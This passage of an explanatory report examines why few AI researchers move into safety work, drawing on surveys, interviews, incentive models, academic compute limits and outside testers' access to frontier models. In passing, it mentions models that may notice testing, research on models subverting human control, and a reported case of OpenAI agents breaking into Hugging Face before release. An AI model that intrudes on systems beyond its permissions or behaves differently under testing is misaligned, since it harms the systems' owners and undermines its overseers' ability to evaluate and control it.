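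Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles, and a second person scored three of the papers. He concludes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his table doesn't support this. Verification averaged about 0.6, and three of the four groups scored between 0.75 and 1. Only full reporting and keeping a structured account of uncertainties scored zero in every group.

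He wants conferences to require independent checks of the most important safety claims, and funders to spend 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets trying to refute well-known results. He recognizes that a laboratory adopting such rules alone would fall behind its competitors, and he would ask much less of exploratory work.

Stricter rules could still make the shortage of safety research worse. If a safety paper needed an outside team to try to refute its results and a capabilities paper didn't, a student who needs a paper every eight months would have one more reason to choose capabilities. Grants to the outside teams would pay for the checks, but the student would still have to wait for them to finish.

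## Doubts about the problem and the logic of individual choice

Researchers may also stay out of safety because they doubt that the danger is urgent or that research would reduce it. They may think other people are better suited to the work, or see little point in making a personal sacrifice for a benefit that everyone shares. Someone with any of these views could still say in a survey that society should prioritize safety more. Doubt about the danger is common, but it may not be the main obstacle. In one set of interviews, researchers who accepted an argument for worrying about advanced AI were no more willing to work on the problem than those who rejected it.

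### Doubt about the danger

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements, several about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

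| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Some people must have agreed with statements that seem to conflict:

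77% + 42% − 100% = 19%

So at least 19% thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that AGI is too far away to worry about. Perhaps they had other catastrophes in mind, such as the misuse of simpler systems. Or they may have thought that a responsible researcher ought to be concerned, but that nobody needs to change jobs over it. Either way, the 70% who want more safety research could easily include many people who see no urgency. But the survey dates from before 2025, and AI has advanced so much since then that fewer researchers may now think AGI is far away.

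Field also asked how well respondents knew some concepts from safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of this idea, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In all, 37% knew at least a little about it.

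People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05), though Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern strong. Familiarity had almost no relationship with whether people thought researchers should be concerned. The largest correlation was 0.09, which could easily be chance in a sample of 111.

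Field suggests that some of the skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the concern may come first. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample could also explain much of the correlation between knowing the research and being concerned. They knew the concepts well, and when asked on a five-point scale whether they agreed that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

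An experiment within the survey tested whether information changes people's opinions. Each respondent read one of four randomly chosen texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news story about AI, and then rated the statements again. If ignorance causes doubt, the warnings should have made people more worried than the news story did. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. A short excerpt also gives people much less information than they would have if they knew the field.

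### Researchers who accept the argument

Field drew the statements from objections raised in earlier interviews with 97 machine learning researchers, held in February and March 2022. Nearly all of the researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. The interviewer presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five accepted the argument at some point in the conversation and 40 didn't. Some who objected thought that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch it before release.

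The interviewer also asked some of them whether they would work on alignment. Fifty people gave a clear answer to both questions.

| | Interested, or already working on it | Not interested |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the argument | 12 | 25 |
| Didn't accept it | 4 | 9 |

Just under a third of each group was interested. If doubt about the danger were the main reason researchers stay away, those who accepted the argument should have been much more interested.

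This comparison is the most direct test of the doubt explanation, but a weak one. The interviewer tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on the problem, so the 13 in the bottom row were probably more sympathetic than other skeptics. The groups are also small, and the interviews predate ChatGPT. A more convincing test would be to ask a large random sample of researchers both questions and then check what they worked on over the next few years.

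More recent interviews also show that researchers' work does not always match their worries. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from universities or the biggest AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive progress.

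Twenty out of 25 is not a fair estimate for AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on related subjects, personal contacts from a safety fellowship, and other participants' recommendations. But because they looked for people who knew the subject, their sample included some who work on it. They recruited 15 of the 25 through papers and workshops, whose topics included AI tools for research and models that improve themselves. Since only five of the 25 did not name the risk, at least ten of those 15 did. Some researchers therefore probably regard automated AI research as one of the gravest dangers while helping to develop it.

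### Doubt that work now would help

A researcher can believe the danger is real and still think nothing useful can be done about it yet. In *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated technical areas of safety research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's overall score is the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

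The table shows the four areas with the highest scores, the three with the lowest, and one that specialists thought important but hard.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
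| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Why very large models can still learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Hidden tendencies of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The exact order means little, because only three or four people rated most of these areas. If one of three raters had answered 2 instead of 5, the average would have been one point lower.

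The specialists' general optimism is clearer. Fifty-two of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, only nine had an average tractability rating below the neutral score of 3.

But this is the opinion of people who had already chosen the field. Most of the 515 invitees had written papers used as examples of the areas, and the instructions encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. A researcher who had decided interpretability was hopeless and gone into robotics would probably not have been invited. The answers were anonymous, so no one could check whether people favored their own specialties. The ranking also leaves out all areas of fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, because too few people rated them.

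Besides, $10 million buys far more work than one researcher can do. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, including computing power, it pays for 20 people for two years:

$10 million ÷ (2 × $250,000) = 20

Someone might expect real progress from a team of 20 and very little from joining the field alone.

The ratings also don't match what researchers publish. Tests for deception and for dangerous capabilities rank near the top, but they are among the rarest topics in Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers. Interpretability is the most common topic in that count, yet one of its central areas, tracing the features and circuits inside a model, ranks 60th of the 76. Specialists disagreed sharply about how important that area is. The mismatch is partly because work on dangerous capabilities often comes out as company or institute reports. Even so, researchers don't seem to choose topics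 mainly by how tractable these specialists think they are.

Someone could test whether doubts about tractability keep people out of safety research by asking researchers outside the field the same questions. If they do, supporters who do no safety work should rate the areas as important but much less tractable than specialists do. Nobody seems to have run such a survey. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked about the value of working on one safety problem today, but a low answer could reflect doubts about tractability, urgency or both.

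### Leaving the work to others

A researcher can also sensibly support safety research and leave it to someone else. Suppose a robotics specialist could write four robotics papers or one safety paper a year, while a language model researcher could write three ordinary papers or two safety papers.

Cost of one safety paper from the robotics specialist: 4 ÷ 1 = 4 other papers

Cost of one safety paper from the language model researcher: 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 other papers

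If people in the field want two more safety papers a year, the language model researcher should write them, and the robotics specialist can be right to stay in robotics even while wanting those papers just as much.

Reasoning like this was common in the 2022 interviews. Researchers who weren't interested in alignment often said it wasn't their problem, because they had other priorities, skills or positions. Some thought they were too far from the forefront of AI to be a good fit. Those who were potentially interested mostly wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Many researchers also assumed that AI companies, governments or society were already dealing with the dangers, or would in time.

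In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from around the world still assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. They rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and judged each more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, even if people took practical steps to reduce it. An academic who agrees with them about who is responsible could reasonably conclude that the extra safety research should come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

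This reasoning explains why most supporters don't switch, but it fails if too many people rely on it. The language model researcher may assume that somebody at an AI company is even better suited. A researcher who thinks others are already handling the problem may not know that safety organizations employed only about 600 technical staff in 2025. Many machine learning researchers have also moved to language models since the interviews, so fewer can now say their skills are far from what safety research needs.

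If division of labor keeps supporters of safety research from doing it, those whose skills are closest to it should move into it most often. Researchers could test this with publication records, by comparing the earlier topics of people who start writing safety papers with those of people who don't. They could also tell a random half of a sample how few people work on safety, and see whether that half becomes more willing to join than the rest. This information should matter to people who thought others were dealing with the problem, but not to people who doubt that the problem exists. No one appears to have published either study.

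### Shared benefits and private costs

Even researchers who are well suited to safety work and think it useful may each do better by staying where they are. David Krueger, a coauthor of the 2025 interview study, describes a problem of this kind in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts from 2023 and 2024. He thinks the underlying problem with AI is that the world is very bad at global coordination. He compares it to climate change, where scientists have agreed for decades but countries still haven't taken effective action together.

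The same logic can apply to individual researchers. In a hypothetical field of 100, each researcher who switches to safety makes AI a little safer, which is worth 0.5 points to every member. The one who switches loses 10 points in publications, pay and time spent learning a new subject.

| Number who switch | Result for each person who switches | Result for each person who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
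| 1 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | – |

If 40 people switch, all 100 are better off than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a researcher who switches loses 10 points and gains only 0.5. So nobody switches, even though all 100 could sincerely say in a survey that society should give safety more priority. They would be asking for a change in what everyone does, which is worth far more to each of them than switching alone.

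An outside funder could solve this by covering the loss. Paying 40 people slightly more than 9.5 points each would cost about 380 points, while the benefits to the whole field would total 2,000 (40 × 0.5 × 100).

The example assumes that researchers care only about themselves. Suppose instead that a researcher values a point for somebody else at a fraction *w* of a point for themselves. Switching is then worthwhile if

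0.5 + *w* × 99 × 0.5 > 10

which is true when *w* is above about 0.19. Researchers who cared about their colleagues even a fifth as much as about themselves would switch. Since safer AI would benefit billions of people, far less concern for others should be enough in reality. So selfishness is a poor explanation for researchers who think their own work would make a real difference. It works better together with doubt about tractability, when people think a large effort would help but that their own part in it would be negligible.

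The penalty for switching may also fall as the field grows, because there are more jobs, collaborators and reviewers who understand the work. If it falls by 0.25 points for every other person who has already switched, until it reaches zero, the first person still has a net loss of 9.5 points. But once more than 38 have switched, the penalty is less than the 0.5 points a newcomer gains, so the rest will follow without payment and funders would need to support only the first people to switch. The jump in safety papers in 2024 might have been the start of this process, although the interest that ChatGPT created would also explain it.

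Some safety problems need many participants before anyone's effort produces results, so one researcher's decision to join would make little difference. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks work on protecting AI systems, and many of its most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. They tend to require deep technical research or cooperation between AI companies, security organizations and governments, and no single organization can take them all on.

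If supporters stay out of safety research because they would personally lose by switching, they should switch when somebody makes up the loss, or when they know that many colleagues will switch too. None of the opinion surveys included questions about either condition. The growth in grants in 2026 may be a rough test, since it should bring in established researchers from other subjects if this explanation is right. METR's unfilled jobs suggest that money alone won't always be enough.

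### What researchers say and what they do

People often fail to do things they consider important, even when doing them wouldn't require a career change. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about whether they thought about the unintended consequences of their own inventions, such as a language tool spreading prejudice. Nine of the 20 worked mainly in AI or related areas. The interviewees generally considered it important to think about such consequences but rarely did so. The main barriers were the lack of an established method and the academic pressure to make fast progress and publish.

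Division of labor is a poor excuse for researchers not to consider how their own project might go wrong, because they are often in the best position to see it. Considering this also takes much less effort than moving to a new field. If researchers often neglect even this, it is unsurprising that few of those who want more safety research do it themselves. The sample was small, though, and Do and colleagues relied on researchers' accounts of their own habits.

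Five or six months after the 2022 interviews, 82 of the 86 researchers who received a follow-up email replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 had taken any new action at work because of it.

None of those 12 had expressed interest in working on alignment during the interview. They had either said no or not given an answer. Eleven of the 13 people who had been potentially interested replied to the follow-up, and none of them had done anything new. Among those who had said no, a quarter had. If the interested people had been just as likely to act, about three of the 11 would have done so, and the chance of none doing so would have been only 4%:

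0.75^11 ≈ 0.04

With so few people, this result could be due to chance, and a "new action" might be as small as reading a paper. But the result suggests that asking supporters whether they would switch wouldn't reveal what is holding them back. A better test would offer some of them a suitable project, others a salary, and others a group of colleagues to join, then record who switched.

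## Access to computing power and models

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four high-end chips at a time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Having so few chips limits which safety questions academics can study, but it probably explains little of safety's low share of papers, because academics who do capabilities research have the same few chips. Some safety questions also depend on models and training records that companies keep private, so more chips alone wouldn't answer them.

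### What academic groups can run

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Most could use between one and eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models) for days at a time. Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting computing power online, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with what their institution provided at 3 out of 5 or lower.

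The team then timed short stretches of training and worked out how long full training would take. This table shows the results for four GPUs and several sizes of Pythia, an openly released family of language models. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 8 days |
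| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 31 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 69 days |

An RTX 3090 GPU cost about $1,300 and an A100 about $19,000. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, the newest of the three. So a well-equipped academic could train a small language model from scratch, but not one comparable to the models behind commercial chatbots.

A sample of fifty people recruited through Twitter and word of mouth is weak, but larger studies found the same typical figure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing. The median paper in 2025 reported hardware about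 as powerful as four A100 GPUs, nearly 14 times the 2020 level. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

Papers often report fewer GPUs than their authors used. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with the first authors' own accounts and found that 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, while 15% had used fewer. Access to GPUs is also very unequal, which the median doesn't show. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 15 of the 229 respondents who gave a number had 86% of the group's GPUs.

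Governments lend out some computing power. The US pilot of a National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*. CSET, the Georgetown center that ETO belongs to, estimates that the pilot's first six computing systems had the power of about 5,000 H100s. If 900 teams shared all of it equally, each would have:

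5,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 5.6 H100s

That would be a big improvement for most academics, but the whole pool is about 1/340 of what OpenAI had. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version.

### What different kinds of safety research need

| Kind of research | What it needs | Feasible outside the big companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Little or no compute | Yes |
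| Attacking a chatbot with prompts | An account, or an open-weight model | Yes, if the company allows it |
| Interpretability on small models | The model's parameters and a few GPUs | Yes |
| Further training to make a model safer | An open-weight model and a few GPUs | Yes, for small and medium models |
| How behavior changes as models grow | Many models of different sizes | Partly, with released families |
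| Internals of a leading closed model | The company's private parameters | Only with the company's help |
| Testing before release | The unreleased model | Only with the company's help |
| Whether training rewards deception | The company's training records | Only with the company's help |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it, study its internals and train it further. This lets researchers do a lot of safety research without paying to train a model from scratch. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most. The best open-weight models are fairly close in capability to the leading closed ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the company estimated the gap at three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

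Downloading an open model is free, but running it takes memory. If each parameter takes up two bytes, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, which fits on two A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 A100s. Researchers can shrink models to save memory or pay someone else to run them, but a paid service may only let them send prompts and read the answers, and interpretability research needs access to the model's internals. So a typical academic group can study the internals of a medium-sized open model much more easily than those of the strongest one.

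Results from smaller models may not hold for the most capable ones. A model that can't tell when someone is testing it, for example, is a poor subject for research on models that behave well only during tests.

### Access to frontier models

Even a test of the finished product can miss serious dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do damage there. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, not only on the model. And a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in getting more access, but a recent incident supports its first reason. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, long before the final version that outside testers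 would usually see.

Outside evaluators have usually had limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

Some companies have given outside researchers more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies decided which private information METR could publish.

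In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to study, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

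The terms gave the groups much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. Apollo kept the right to publicly describe the limits on its work, so readers of its final report should be able to judge how much the findings cover.

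Government testers also depend on the companies' cooperation to get access to models, however much computing power they have. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for approved partners only, and reportedly withheld it from the UK's AI Security Institute (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

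### Accounts, safeguards and the law

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime has to ask it to, which can look like abuse to the company. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) lists account suspension and legal reprisal as risks for outside auditors. A common proposal is a safe harbor, a promise that people who test in good faith and follow certain rules won't face either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would make this protection conditional on responsible disclosure and on not misusing sensitive information. Companies could offer much of this protection in their contracts without waiting for a law.

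A safe harbor only protects researchers who already have access to the model. It wouldn't make a company share private data or an unreleased system. *Enabling External Scrutiny* therefore also suggests laws that would require companies to cooperate with important research they might prefer to refuse.

Safeguards against misuse can also block safety research. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes systems that give the public a restricted model and vetted organizations a less restricted one. Anthropic acknowledged that its restrictions could affect some legitimate security work. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* says its author had not seen safety researchers complain about refusals, but a commenter replied that safeguards against hacking had become "a huge issue for our control work". Such complaints show that the problem exists but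 don't establish how many projects it has stopped.

### Whether compute explains safety's low share

A shortage of compute lowers safety's share of AI research only if it holds back safety research more than other research, for instance because safety projects need more compute. Suppose a university has enough chips for 100 projects, five of them on safety. If it doubled its chips and researchers kept the same interests, it might run 200 projects, ten of them on safety, and the share would still be 5%.

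They would have to need a lot more. Say academics gave 30% of their compute to safety, and each safety paper used *k* times as much as any other paper. Safety's share of papers would be

(0.3 ÷ *k*) ÷ (0.3 ÷ *k* + 0.7)

This comes to 8.3%, the share at leading conferences in 2026, when *k* is about 4.7.

There is no sign that safety research uses more GPUs than other AI research. When Hao and colleagues compared types of research, only work on training models from scratch used significantly more GPUs. Papers on security, a category that includes robustness and privacy, had a lower median than others, though the difference could be due to chance. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and projects that nobody could afford never became papers, though that is also true of capabilities research.

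Academics avoid topics that need a lot of computing power. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic labs produced about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In machine learning topics where papers increasingly mentioned things like GPUs, the share of papers by purely academic teams tended to fall.

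Many academics turned instead to models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied Google's language model BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Some of this work examined how BERT works, which is close to interpretability. A shortage of computing power could therefore push academics toward some kinds of safety research, because analyzing a finished model takes much less of it than building a better one.

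Organizations with plenty of compute don't seem to do far more safety research than others, which suggests that compute isn't the main obstacle. Safety made up 17% of big companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of universities', and the 17% probably overstates the companies' effort. Anthropic estimated that it gave safety only 6% of its research compute.

Safety research has also grown while academics have fallen further behind OpenAI in computing power. The number of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences grew more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold. Universities accounted for 795 of the 1,178 safety papers covered in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*.

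Fellowships show how much researchers can do on a modest budget. At the 2024 price that Khandelwal and colleagues give for a five-year rental of eight A100s, a MATS fellow's monthly compute allowance of $8,000 pays for about six:

$650,000 ÷ (60 months × 8) ≈ $1,350 per A100 per month

$8,000 ÷ $1,350 ≈ 6

Renting computing power for short periods usually costs more, so a MATS fellow may get no more of it than a typical academic has. Yet MATS led more of the safety papers in the conference count than any other listed safety organization.

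Papers written with few chips still seem to get noticed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90% of all the reported computing power but only 27 to 32% of the citations.

### How compute shapes the questions researchers ask

For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 US AI researchers in 2022. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one, which suggests that a shortage changes projects more often than it prevents them. If their budget doubled, about half said they would spend first on more staff, and about a fifth on compute. The need for compute may have grown since, because the survey predates ChatGPT and researchers who used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough.

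More recently, Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reported that 15% of practitioners named compute and other resources as their biggest bottleneck in safety work, while 30% named problems with human feedback. Prolific sells access to people who provide such feedback, so the 30% figure warrants more caution than the 15%.

The topics of safety papers partly fit the idea that researchers choose topics they have enough computing power to study. Interpretability and red-teaming, which can be done with a few GPUs, make up 54% of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 57% of academics used their GPUs to analyze models, but only 17% trained even small ones from scratch. Academics mostly can't run experiments that need a series of large models, such as tests of whether a safety method still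 works as models grow.

Compute costs can't be the only reason some safety topics get more papers than others. Agent foundations research needs hardly any computing power, yet it accounts for under 2% of safety papers. Papers on deception and control are even rarer, although researchers can do some experiments on those topics with open-weight models.

As AI does more of the research, lack of access to models could start to limit how much safety research gets done. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety groups will need the same models as company staff to use large amounts of AI labor. If a company's researchers can hand experiments to an unreleased model and outsiders can't, the outsiders will get less done, even on questions that need only four GPUs.
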